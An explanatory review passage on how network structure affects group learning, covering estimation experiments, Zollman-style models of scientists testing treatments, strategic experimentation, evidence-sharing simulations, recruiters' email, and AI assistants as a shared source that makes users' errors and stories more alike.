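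The networks became more centralized over time, as people connected to the best performers. This doesn't contradict Golub and Jackson's result, which concerns whether very large crowds reach the truth. In a group of 12 whose members have information of unequal quality, giving more influence to the better informed can reduce error. When the clear plots went to different people after round 10, the networks became slightly less centralized while participants looked for new sources.

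Following the best performer can't be the whole explanation, because even the best performers gained from contact. Someone who is best overall is still wrong on some rounds, and people tended to rely more on others when their own first estimate was poor. The size of the gain depends on how the best performers are chosen. In the first experiment, people with the best final answers had about 20% less error than the best people working alone, while those with the best answers before contact had only about 7% less. Their first estimates were no better than those of people working alone, so the benefit came from the exchange and not from learning to read the plots.

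The groups also gained from having several good sources. During the later rounds of each half, averaging the estimates of roughly the four best past performers worked better than averaging all 12 or relying on the single best. Choosing the best performers improves accuracy, and averaging several of them gives their errors a chance to cancel, which a group loses if it pays attention only to its current leader.

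These results depend on quick and reliable feedback. Participants learned the correct answer within minutes and did the same kind of task 20 times, whereas someone forecasting economic growth may wait a year for each result. In simulations, the advantage of choosing whom to follow shrank as the feedback became noisier, until the groups did no better than people working alone. Switching sources quickly worked well when the best sources changed often, but when they changed rarely, groups that switched more slowly eventually became more accurate.

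## Models of scientists who share test results

Participants in the estimation experiments received their information whatever they believed, but scientists have to choose what information to collect, and their beliefs affect that choice. A doctor who thinks a new drug is worse than the old one stops prescribing it and learns nothing more about it. If every doctor stops, nobody will find out whether the new drug was actually better.

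Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler has two machines and must play each one to learn how often it pays. In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled networks of people who face such a choice and also see their neighbours' results. They had in mind cases such as African farmers deciding whether to plant a new seed. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied their model to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and found that a community could be more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results.

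This resembles the advantage of slow networks in the search simulations, but the cause is different. Agents in those simulations copied solutions whose quality everyone could see, while Zollman's scientists share data that can be misleading.

### One round with four scientists

Suppose four scientists know that the old treatment works half the time. They don't know how often the new one works, but each starts with a mildly favourable belief, which the model represents as a beta distribution, Beta(3, 2). Someone with this belief reasons as if they had already seen three successes and two failures. After s successes in n further trials, their estimate of the success rate is

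estimate = (3 + s) / (5 + n)

Before any trials the estimate is 3/5 = 0.6, so all four scientists test the new treatment. Each treats ten patients, and they get 2, 5, 7 and 5 successes respectively. The table shows what they conclude if each sees only their own results, if each also sees the results of two neighbours in a ring, and if everyone sees all the results.

| Scientist | Successes in 10 trials | Estimate alone | Estimate in a ring | Estimate with full sharing |
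|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.489 |
| Second | 5 | 0.533 | 0.486 | 0.489 |
| Third | 7 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.489 |
| Fourth | 5 | 0.533 | 0.486 | 0.489 |

With full sharing, everyone counts 19 successes in 40 trials and estimates 22/45 = 0.489. This is below 0.5, so all four go back to the old treatment. They then get no more evidence about the new one, so they have no reason to reconsider.

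In the ring, the third scientist sees 17 successes in 30 trials, estimates 20/35 = 0.571 and keeps testing. If six of her next ten patients recover, the second and fourth scientists see this, raise their estimates to 23/45 = 0.511 and start testing again. The first scientist will then see their results and may start again too.

The third scientist bases her estimate on 30 trials, whereas with full sharing everyone would have 40, so she is no better a judge than her colleagues would be. Full sharing gives everyone the best estimate available at that moment, but because they all have the same estimate, they all stop together.

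If the new treatment works 60% of the time, the chance that all four scientists stop after the first round is about 7% with full sharing, about 2% in the ring, and lower still if they work alone. But if they worked alone, the first scientist, who had only two successes, would give up and never hear that others had done better.

### Slower communities are more reliable

Bala and Goyal proved a result of this kind for communities of infinite size. If people stand in an endless line and each see only the results of the two people beside them, they are certain to settle on the better option, under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. This is no longer guaranteed if the line also contains a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone can see, because a run of bad luck in that family can discourage everyone at once from trying the better option.

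Zollman used simulations to test whether this also happens in small communities, and whether the royal family does harm because it is central or just because it adds links. In his model, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. The scientists consider only two possibilities, that the new treatment is slightly better or that it is slightly worse. They start with random beliefs, and in each round each scientist gives 1,000 patients the treatment they currently favour. A simulation ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

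He compared a ring, a fully connected network, and a "wheel", which is a ring with one member whom everyone can see. In communities of every size he tested, the ring found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the fully connected network. The fully connected network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the ring. With ten scientists, a fully connected network finds the better treatment in about 89% of simulations and a ring in about 97%.

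Zollman then simulated every possible network of six scientists, running each one 10,000 times. The networks' success rates ranged from 80% to 90%, and successful communities took between 200 and 1,400 rounds on average to become sure. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split them in two. The five fastest had every possible link or were missing at most three. Sometimes a network that was only slightly more reliable than another took much longer.

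Denser networks were less successful, and density predicted success better than any other common measure of the network. Clustering also lowered success, but inequality in the number of links made no difference. Centralization, which mattered so much when people averaged their guesses, therefore does not explain why the wheel was less reliable than the ring.

To see why dense networks failed, Zollman compared the fully connected network of six scientists with the most reliable one. After disappointing results, about four times as many scientists changed treatment in the fully connected network. The last scientist still testing the new treatment was also almost three times as likely to stop in the next round there. Shared data had kept everyone's beliefs closer to 50%, so a single batch of bad results more often led the last tester to stop.

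All of this assumes that the new treatment is better. If it is worse, every community eventually drops it, and a dense one does so sooner. A real community doesn't know whether the new treatment is better, so cutting links would protect good new treatments but also prolong the use of bad ones.

### How close the two treatments have to be

The new treatment is better by only 0.1 percentage points. In a batch of 1,000 patients, it produces 501 successes on average, but chance typically moves the total up or down by about 16, so it falls short of 500 in about 46% of batches. If it worked 52.5% of the time, it would fall short in only about 5%.

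*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings and found that the ring's advantage depends on the problem being difficult in this way. With ten scientists and 1,000 patients per round, the gap in success between the ring and the fully connected network was below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time. At 52.5% and above there was no gap, but the ring was still slower.

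The gap also shrank when scientists had more data, either because each treated more patients per round or because they shared results with everyone in a large community. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring found it 100% of the time. But the fully connected network took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the ring.

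Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stays the same however much the treatments differ. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, so the ring may still have an advantage too small for their simulations to detect. They conclude that fewer links help only when the treatments are very similar, the samples are small and there are few scientists.

They also point out that the resulting advice would be odd, since scientists would have to ignore each other's data exactly when data are scarce. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called cutting links "a robustly poor recommendation". The published article is milder and says that their results should lower confidence in the effect "at least to some degree".

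The milder wording fits the evidence better. Plenty of real research involves small teams, small samples and small differences, and nobody knows how much of it falls in the range where the effect appears. But the critics have a strong point about stakes. With Zollman's settings, a community that chooses the worse treatment loses one success per 1,000 patients. When the treatments differ by more, a mistake does more harm, but a community that shares everything is also less likely to make one.

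### Keeping tests going without cutting links

Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have scientists share everything and be slower to give up on a theory. They suggest requiring more evidence to reject a theory, or having researchers who are more stubborn or more willing to explore.

Zollman had already examined stubbornness in a second version of the model, published in 2010, in which scientists hold beta distributions about both treatments, like the four in the example above. In its basic form, the two numbers in each distribution are at most 4, so a first batch of 1,000 patients easily outweighs the starting belief. When Zollman allowed numbers in the thousands, scientists could start out as if they had already treated thousands of patients, and a few bad batches no longer changed their minds.

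This reversed the order of the networks. In communities of seven, the ring, the wheel and the fully connected network did about equally well when the numbers ranged up to about 3,000. With still stronger beliefs, the fully connected network was by far the best, because its members kept testing both treatments long enough for the pooled data to convince everyone. In the ring, stubborn scientists saw too little data to change their minds, and many communities had still not reached agreement after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

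Either limited communication or strong beliefs can therefore provide the "transient diversity" that Smaldino and colleagues find in models of problem solving, but a community with both can disagree for too long.

Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Researchers had suggested since 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and some doctors reported successful treatment with antibiotics. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea for over 20 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that it was correct, for which they received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

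The case shows how one influential study can end a line of research, but it fits the model imperfectly. Palmer's error came from using a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, not from bad luck, so examining more samples the same way would not have corrected it. At least one doctor, John Lykoudis, also did continue. He treated patients in Greece with antibiotics from 1958, reportedly with great success, but could not get his results published. Better communication of his findings might have shortened the delay.

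Exploration has much the same effect as stubbornness. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) in which eight scientists usually choose the option that has worked best so far but sometimes try the other one. Scientists in the ring got better results than those in the fully connected network when they rarely explored, but worse results when they explored more often. Both differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognize.

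These models also assume that scientists accept their colleagues' data at face value. O'Connor and Weatherall (2018) instead let scientists discount results from people whose beliefs differed from their own. *Ignorance in Social Networks* reports that when everyone could see everyone else's results, 40% of these simulations, across all settings, ended with everyone right and 10% with everyone wrong. In the other 50%, the community split into one camp that was sure of the better treatment and another that ignored the first camp's results, so the links between the camps were of little use.

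Seeing others' choices without the results is also a problem. In Xi and Toyokawa's *Collective Behavior Emerging from Social Learning Strategies and Network Structures*, 50 simulated agents saw only which of two options their neighbours picked. Sparse networks protected the agents from following each other to the worse option, but only if they explored enough on their own and didn't rely too heavily on others.

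### Larger communities with a deadline

Zollman ran his 2007 simulations until the scientists agreed, but most communities have less time. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) gave communities of 3 to 96 scientists a fixed number of rounds, then counted how many members favoured the better option. The two options worked 50% and 49% of the time, and each scientist ran one trial per round.

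After 2,000 rounds, sparse networks were best only in communities of up to eight. In communities of 12 or more, success rose with density until networks had about 35% of all possible links, then fell. After 10,000 rounds, the peak had moved down to about 20% and sparse networks were best in communities of up to 12, because a community with more time can do well even if news spreads more slowly.

This seems to conflict with the near-perfect results that Rosenstock and colleagues found in large, fully connected communities, but the amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Their 100 scientists could treat up to 100,000 patients per round, while 96 scientists with one trial each produce 96 results. A large community that gathers data slowly can still settle on the wrong option early.

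Communities with the same average success can also fail in different ways. Among 48 scientists, Jonard and colleagues found about the same average success, close to 80%, at network densities of 0.04 and 0.78. In a typical simulation of the sparse networks, about 80% of the members were right, and simulations in which most were wrong were rare. In the dense networks, everyone was right in about three-quarters of the simulations and everyone was wrong in the rest. A health service might prefer the sparse network, because some doctors would always be using the better treatment and could show the others. A committee that has to adopt one policy for everybody benefits less from a dissenting minority, unless it listens to them.

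Jonard and colleagues also arranged 96 scientists in tightly linked teams. The best results came from teams of 12 to 24 with about 10% of the links moved at random, mostly to scientists outside the team. Each team agreed quickly, sometimes on the wrong option, and the outside links let other teams correct the mistake.

### Leaving the tests to others

The scientists in Zollman's model never think ahead. They use whichever treatment looks better today and would never test a doubtful one just to learn about it. People who think ahead have a reason to test more, because a discovery can be useful for years, but they also have a reason to test less, because a colleague may do the testing for them (economists call this free-riding).

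Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, showed that players test too little whenever they base their choices only on their current beliefs, because they free-ride on each other's tests. In their model, everyone sees everyone else's results. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, studied what happens when people see only their neighbours' results.

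In their model, a new technology either works or doesn't. Testing it has a steady cost. If the technology works, successes come at random times, and a single success proves that it works. People see their neighbours' successes but not how much their neighbours are testing. Each person therefore gives up if no success has appeared by a certain time. Contact with others makes people give up earlier for two reasons. If the neighbours have had time to succeed and haven't, the technology looks less promising. And if the neighbours are likely to find out later anyway, a person's own test is worth less.

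Suppose people think the technology has a 50% chance of working, and that a working technology produces one success per month of testing on average. After t months of testing without a success, the probability that it works is

1 / (1 + eᵗ)

If testing alone is worthwhile until the probability that the technology works falls to 20%, a person with no neighbours stops after 1.39 months without a success. A technology that works has a 25% chance of producing no success in that time, so a lone tester misses a quarter of the good technologies.

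Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that ten such people in a fully connected group do only as much testing in total as one person would do alone, so each tests for about four days and then stops. They finish ten times sooner and share the work, but they still miss a quarter of the good technologies. A fully connected group of 1,000 would also miss a quarter.

In an endless line, by contrast, people have only two neighbours to rely on, so they do much of the testing themselves, and the total amount of testing has no limit. If the technology works, someone discovers this and the news eventually reaches everyone, though it may take a very long time.

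Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn extended this to very large networks with randomly placed links. The denser the network, the less the community learns in total. Welfare, which counts the costs of testing and gives more weight to earlier benefits, first rises with density and then falls. It reaches the highest level that any network can guarantee to every member when people have many neighbours who are still only a tiny share of the community. For example, the number of neighbours could grow with the square root of the population, giving each person about 1,000 contacts in a community of a million.

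The researchers found a similar pattern in networks with a core of people linked to everyone and a periphery linked only to the core. Members of the core test little, if at all, because they hear so much from others, but they pass successes on to the periphery. In these networks, a community can't have both unlimited learning and the highest welfare. Whether more links are better depends on whether the community cares more about eventually knowing the truth or about how soon its members benefit.

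Dense networks fail here because people expect to benefit from others' tests and so test too little themselves. This differs from Zollman's model, where an unlucky batch of results can persuade people to reject the better option. Here success is conclusive, so bad luck can't make people reject a technology that someone has already shown to work. Paying people to test would address the cause more directly than stubborn beliefs would. Philosophers such as Philip Kitcher have argued that scientists already have a similar incentive, because the rewards go to whoever succeeds first, which gives researchers a reason to work on theories they doubt.

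There is some evidence of the same trade-off in industry. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a 2020 study in which Fetter and colleagues examined rules that made American shale gas companies disclose the chemicals they used. Disclosure helped the companies learn from each other, but they innovated less.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Experiments give clearer support to free-riding than to Zollman's account of misleading data. In *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021), volunteers played games in which the results of testing a risky option were useful to the whole group. Both pairs and groups of three tested less in the strategic version of five of the six games (p < 0.05). In the sixth game, a player succeeded after nine seconds, which left little to find out. Some players were "lonely pioneers" who tested while the others waited, and many switched back and forth more often than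 theory predicts.

*Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* let players either try a risky prospect themselves or watch another player's result. Players tested too little overall. The chance to free-ride on the other player's tests had a significant effect, but the study attributes part of the shortfall to mistakes in decision-making.

The experiment closest to Zollman's question found an advantage for dense networks rather than sparse ones. In *Learning in social networks* (Hofstra, Corten and Buskens, 2015), people chose repeatedly between options of uncertain profitability and learned from their own results and from the network. People in denser networks made more profitable choices, and centralization had no effect. Counting profitable choices rewards fast learning, and dense networks also learn faster in Zollman's model, so the result doesn't refute him. It does suggest that when people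 have limited time, the speed of dense networks can matter more than the reliability of sparse ones.

Rosenstock and colleagues mention two other experiments as partial support for sparse networks, but neither reproduces the model's mechanism, in which a run of bad evidence leads everyone to drop a treatment and so stop producing evidence about it. In the number-guessing study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, a good score could not be misleading evidence of this kind. For the second experiment, by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), Zollman (2025) reports in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that in one part a network with mostly local links had smaller individual and collective errors than a fully connected one. But those participants were pooling opinions they already had, so nobody could stop new evidence from being produced by giving up.

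In real communities, people also decide how many contacts to keep. In *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015) let volunteers pay for their own information and for links to others. When links became cheaper, people formed denser networks and the group as a whole bought less information. Each person still had access to about as much information as before, because the extra links made up for the smaller total. People in a network may therefore not notice when the group does less testing.

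## How much each exchange carries: shared evidence and recruiters' email

Two colleagues who meet once a week can discuss one result or twenty. A simulation of agents that trade evidence and an analysis of a company's email examined how much information each exchange carries, whereas most of the studies so far changed who was linked to whom or how often people used their links.

### Agents that trade evidence

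In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents trying to work out whether A or B is true. The correct answer is A. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence, which points to A or B and has a known reliability. Evidence with a reliability of 0.6 points to the correct answer 60% of the time. The average reliability is 0.59, so about 41 of the 100 agents start with evidence for the wrong answer.

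Agents revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. A piece of evidence with reliability q multiplies the odds on the answer it points to by q/(1 − q), which is 1.5 for a reliability of 0.6. If all 100 pieces had this reliability, about 60 would point to A and 40 to B. An agent who saw them all would put the odds on A at 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The group therefore has more than enough evidence to find the truth, if the evidence reaches everyone.

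In each step, agents meet a partner and receive up to k pieces of evidence, without necessarily sending any back. Stein and colleagues call k the communication capacity. They also vary homophily, the tendency to communicate with those who already hold similar beliefs. If an agent's belief is the probability it gives to A, its chance of meeting a particular partner is proportional to

(1 − difference between their beliefs)ʰ

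Here h ranges from 0 to 10 and sets the strength of homophily. When h is 0, all partners are equally likely. When h is 10, an agent with a belief of 0.4 is about 9 times as likely to meet another agent at 0.4 as one at 0.6. If the two camps move to 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio rises to almost 10 million.

Partners never lie, but they choose evidence in proportion to their own belief. If k is 10, a partner who is 90% sure of A passes on its nine strongest pieces for A and its strongest piece for B. The receiver updates only on pieces it hasn't seen, so repeated evidence doesn't make it more confident.

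Suppose two agents started out wrong and neither has heard from anyone else. When one sends evidence to the other, it has only a misleading piece to offer, so the receiver becomes more confident in B. The receiver is then more likely to meet others who favour B, and will pass on less of any evidence for A that it comes across. An agent that has collected only ten misleading pieces, each with a reliability of 0.6, is 98% sure of the wrong answer. A higher capacity speeds this up because one meeting can transfer much of the evidence that agents on one side have collected. The same process leads agents that started out right to the truth.

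### When higher capacity does harm

Stein and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved. For example, an agent that starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.7 has covered half the distance to full confidence in A. Typical simulations ended in these ways:

| | Little or no homophily | High homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | Moderate accuracy, some variety of beliefs | Moderate accuracy, some variety of beliefs |
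| High capacity | Everyone converges on A (the best result) | Two opposed camps (the worst result) |

Low capacity probably limits both the gains and the damage because agents send their strongest pieces of evidence first and seldom share the weaker ones. Beliefs then change less, and the camps don't move as far apart.

More capacity helped on average in the 70,000 simulations that Stein and colleagues analysed, although the study's title might suggest that it usually does harm. The table shows their estimates of how much the average improvement changes when capacity or homophily rises by one standard deviation. The interaction is the change in the effect of capacity when homophily rises by one standard deviation. The last column, calculated from these estimates, shows how far above its mean homophily has to be before more capacity does harm.

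| Agents | Capacity | Homophily | Interaction | Capacity does harm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.22 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| Those that started out wrong | 0.17 | −0.47 | −0.17 | 1.0 |
| Those that started out right | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.12 | 2.2 |

For the whole population, the effect of capacity is 0.22 − 0.16 × homophily, which reaches zero when homophily is about 1.4. If the simulated values of h were evenly spaced from 0 to 10, this is an h of about 9. The effect reaches zero at an h of about 8 for agents that started out wrong. For those that started out right, the zero point is above the highest value tested, so they benefit from more capacity at every level of homophily in the simulations.

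These thresholds are approximate because the analysis fits straight lines to effects that may be curved. The estimates support a narrower claim than the title: more capacity does harm when agents communicate almost entirely with those who agree with them. Even in the worst conditions, the population's beliefs improved on average, so "harm" here means a smaller improvement than with less capacity.

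At high homophily, extra capacity mainly holds back the agents that started out wrong, which have the most to learn, and the average doesn't show this. The results were weaker when the evidence was more reliable, because few agents start out wrong and they have more trouble forming a stable camp.

### Which evidence agents pass on

Suppose an agent has three pieces of evidence for A and eight for B, each with a reliability of 0.6. It is 88% sure of B. If k is 10, it passes on about one piece for A and all eight for B. A newcomer with no other evidence would then be 94% sure of B, more confident than the sender despite having seen less evidence, because the sender left out two pieces for A.

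Stein and colleagues describe their agents as processing information perfectly. The agents do weigh each piece correctly, but they ignore how the sender chose it. An ideal reasoner who knew how senders choose evidence would expect someone who favours B to send mostly evidence for B, and would allow for that. The simulation therefore shows what can happen when people take an honest but selective account at face value, which is probably common, but it doesn't show that free exchange would mislead ideal reasoners.

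Selection helps explain why the camps last, but not how they begin, since at first each agent has only one piece of evidence to send. If agents passed on everything they had, one meeting between the camps could bring a lot of contrary evidence into the wrong one, and its members would then spread it. Homophily might then delay agreement rather than prevent it. The simulations would not always show whether agreement was delayed or prevented, because they stopped after 1,000 interactions in which no agent changed sides.

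Stein and colleagues did vary the sharing rule, but they made it more selective. Their results stayed mostly the same when agents shared only evidence that supported their own belief. The results also held when agents could send evidence to several others at once, and when agents tended to reject evidence from outside their own group. None of the variations described in the main article had agents choose evidence without regard to their beliefs.

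*Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (Wang, Civilini and colleagues, 2026) models exchange without such selection. Agents draw balls from a box to estimate the mix of colours, and those that share pass all their draws to their neighbours, whatever the colours. An agent's expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of draws it sees. If five agents draw ten balls each and all share, each sees 30 draws in a ring and 50 in a fully connected network, so full connection makes the error 40% lower than in the ring.

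However, when sharing was optional and senders were penalised for each neighbour, the ring had the lowest error of all 21 possible networks of five agents. The fully connected network could carry the most information, but its members were the least likely to share. The model shows that dense networks can be accurate when sharing is complete, but that a network's capacity helps little if people have a reason not to share. It isn't a direct test of Stein and colleagues' explanation, because it has no homophily and agents don't forward what they hear.

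Agents can also become divided because of how they judge their sources. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated agents that wanted only to be accurate but didn't know how reliable others were. A common strategy for judging reliability led to polarization, and so did the network itself. The two effects reinforced each other and were worse in larger networks.

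Whether more contact between camps helps depends on how people use what they hear. In *The Spread of Beliefs in Partially Modularized Communities*, Goldstone, Dubova and colleagues (2023) simulated 200 agents in separate communities, choosing among ten opinions of different value. Some agents added up the support for each opinion, so opinions held by many neighbours gained weight. Others averaged the support, regardless of how many neighbours held the opinion. Links between communities led to better opinions in the groups that added up support and worse ones in the groups that averaged it.

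### Discussion within one political party

People who share a political outlook don't necessarily make the same factual mistakes. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019), groups of only Democrats or only Republicans answered factual questions on politically sensitive topics, such as how much unemployment had changed during Barack Obama's presidency. The two online experiments had 2,240 participants, according to the magazine Inverse. Participants saw the average answer of others in their group and could then revise their own.

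Individual answers became 35% more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). Democrats' and Republicans' answers also moved closer together, even though the two groups had no contact with each other.

This finding and Stein and colleagues' simulation seem to conflict because they concern different kinds of homophily. Members of a party can disagree widely about the unemployment rate, with some guessing too high and others too low, so moving towards the party's average can reduce their errors, as in the averaging models of estimation. In the simulation, agents seek out others who agree with them on the question they are trying to answer, so those who are wrong meet others who are wrong in the same direction.

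The exchanges also differed in that participants in the experiment received one number combining several people's answers and could not choose which evidence to pass on. This is closer to low capacity than high capacity. Stein and colleagues consider the results compatible because moderate communication also produced large gains in their model when homophily was high.

Becker and colleagues didn't test what happens when party members exchange arguments or news articles instead of an average. Becker notes that participants had a reason to be accurate. A group that wants to stir up controversy may behave differently.

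Putting more information in each exchange can help even when people share only their answers. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* reports an experiment in which people judged whether news items were true and saw other people's judgements. Some exchanged yes-or-no answers, while others exchanged probabilities, which also show how sure someone is. People of all political leanings were more likely to revise their judgement in the right direction when they exchanged probabilities. After the researchers accounted for differences between participants and news items, the odds of this were almost eight times as high as with yes-or-no answers. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since a person can change a probability slightly but can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no answer.

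Outside experiments like these, people often choose whom to listen to, and politics can affect that choice even when politics is irrelevant. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that participants thought people who shared their politics were better at an unrelated task, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. By contrast, in Almaatouq and colleagues' experiments on adaptive networks, people who saw everyone's results tended to follow those who had done well.

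Stein and colleagues argue that designers of social media should consider limiting the flow of information. A large field experiment gives some reason for caution about applying the model so directly. During the 2020 American election, researchers cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims. But the researchers changed homophily, not capacity, and political information and news were only a small part of what users saw from these sources. The experiment doesn't rule out stronger effects in communities that discuss little besides politics.

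### New information from close and distant contacts

The agents in Stein and colleagues' model pass around the same 100 pieces of evidence and never gather more, unlike Zollman's scientists, who do. So two agents that have told each other everything have nothing left to exchange. Real colleagues keep learning new things, so someone who talks to the same few people every day may still hear plenty of news.

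Aral and Van Alstyne illustrate this with two people, Alex and Beth. Alex has two distant contacts who know different things and each tell him two. Beth has two close contacts who know exactly the same things and each tell her three. The table shows how many new things each can expect to hear.

| What each contact knows | Alex | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 things | 4 | 3.75 |
| 12 things | 4 | 5.25 |
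| 4 things, all replaced before Beth talks to her second contact | 4 | 6 |

In the first case, Beth's first contact tells her three new things. The second contact knows four things and tells her three, but only one of the four is still new to her, so she has a three-in-four chance of hearing it. The second contact is less likely to repeat the first if each knows more, and repeats nothing if the news changes between conversations. Close contacts can therefore provide more new information than distant ones when there are many topics or topics change quickly.

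Aral and Van Alstyne tested these ideas at an executive recruiting firm with 14 offices in the United States. Recruiters there relied heavily on email to exchange news about candidates and jobs. The researchers collected more than 125,000 messages, covering ten months between 2002 and 2004, from the 87% of eligible employees who agreed to take part, and combined them with the firm's records of projects and revenue.

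The researchers measured bandwidth as the number of messages a recruiter received per contact each month, which averaged about 6. A recruiter's network counted as diverse if their contacts had little to do with each other. To measure content, they used software to count keywords in each message. A message that often mentions "dog", "cat" and "veterinarian", for example, is probably about pets. The more the keywords varied between a recruiter's messages, the more diverse the information. They multiplied this diversity by the number of messages to estimate the total amount of new information.

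As expected, bandwidth fell as recruiters' networks became more diverse. When a recruiter's network became more diverse by one standard deviation, messages per contact fell by about 21% on average. Up to a point, recruiters with larger networks exchanged more messages per contact, so the drop wasn't simply due to having less time for each contact.

Network diversity was more strongly associated with the diversity of incoming information than bandwidth was, while bandwidth was more strongly associated with the total amount of new information. An increase of one standard deviation in network diversity was associated with an increase of about 0.15 standard deviations in the diversity of incoming information, compared with 0.085 for bandwidth. For the total amount of new information, the increases were 0.07 for network diversity and 0.35 for bandwidth.

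Bandwidth had the stronger association with total new information, but that link is partly built into the measures because both depend on the number of messages. The total is the number of messages multiplied by their diversity, and its correlation with the number of messages was 0.98. The diversity of incoming information is a better test of whether the content varied, and it was more strongly associated with a diverse network than with bandwidth. However, it relies on keyword counts, which can miss new facts about a familiar topic.

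The same problem affects the evidence on changing topics. Aral and Van Alstyne measured how much the keywords in contacts' email changed from day to day. When the keywords changed more, bandwidth was more strongly associated with total new information, as the example of Alex and Beth predicts. Bandwidth also mattered more when contacts covered more topics, and network diversity mattered less when contacts' information overlapped. But none of these patterns appeared for the diversity of incoming information. The results therefore fit the theory, but the evidence that close contacts send more information is clearer than the evidence that they send more novel information.

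Recruiters who received more new information also tended to perform better. An increase of one standard deviation in the total was associated with about $2,900 more revenue per recruiter per month, when the average was about $21,000. It was also associated with projects finishing about 13 days sooner. These gains shrank as the amount of new information grew, and above the average amount, more of it was associated with lower revenue. Aral and Van Alstyne suggest that recruiters may have had all the information they needed for a decision, or more than they could process. They don't claim that new information caused the better results, because successful recruiters may attract more of it.

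All these measures describe what was new to one recruiter, which may not have been new to the firm. If a recruiter tells four close colleagues about a candidate, each of them learns something, but the firm still knows of only one candidate. A distant contact who writes once a month may add more to what the group knows, even if each recruiter learns more from close colleagues.

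## AI assistants as a shared source for many people

An AI assistant can also tell each person something that is new to them but not to the group. If a thousand people ask the same assistant for a business idea, each may get one they hadn't thought of, but many of them may get the same one. In network terms, the assistant is a hub that everyone gets information from, like the hubs in Becker and colleagues' centralized groups. Its users' ideas and errors can become more alike even if the users never communicate with each other, so a study that maps only the contacts between people would treat them as independent.

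Consulting the same assistant can make each person's estimate more accurate but the group's combined estimate less accurate. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, each with an independent error of typically 10 units. They all ask the same assistant, whose answer is typically off by 5 units, and each person moves halfway towards that answer.

| | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average of all 100 |
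|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 10 | 1 |
| With the assistant | 5.6 | 2.5 |

Everyone takes on half of the assistant's error, and averaging can't remove it because it is the same for everyone. The 100 people now count as about 5 by the formula for the effective number of opinions. With these figures, the assistant still makes the combined answer more accurate in groups of fewer than 12, because averaging without it would have cancelled less of their own error.

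Using several assistants helps if they make different mistakes. If half of the 100 people used a second assistant with independent errors, the group's average would typically be off by 1.8 units. If the two assistants' errors correlated at 0.39, as the errors of the nine language models in Kohli's study did, the average would typically be off by 2.1 units.

Researchers call this kind of dependence on one system "algorithmic monoculture". According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), earlier work found that it can make different users' errors and decisions correlated. For example, if many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all wrongly reject the same person. But experiments on AI assistants have mostly measured how similar people's texts and ideas become, not whether people make the same mistakes.

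An assistant can play two roles in a group. As a source, it supplies its own ideas, answers or wording. As a mediator, it works with what members contribute, for example by summarizing their views. The danger of a shared source is clearest in the first role.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had access to AI.

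Stories by writers who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its audience and how likely a publisher was to develop it. Most of the gain went to people who had scored low on a creativity test, and the most creative writers gained little.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, or 100 on the scale used here. Access to AI raised a story's similarity to the others in its condition by less than one point, but the scores of stories written without AI spanned only about eight points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer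 to the AI's ideas, which suggests that these writers stayed near the starting point it gave them.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the writers together produce a narrower range of stories. The change might suit a publisher who wants a hundred competent stories better than one looking for a single unusual story.

### Suggestions that change how people write

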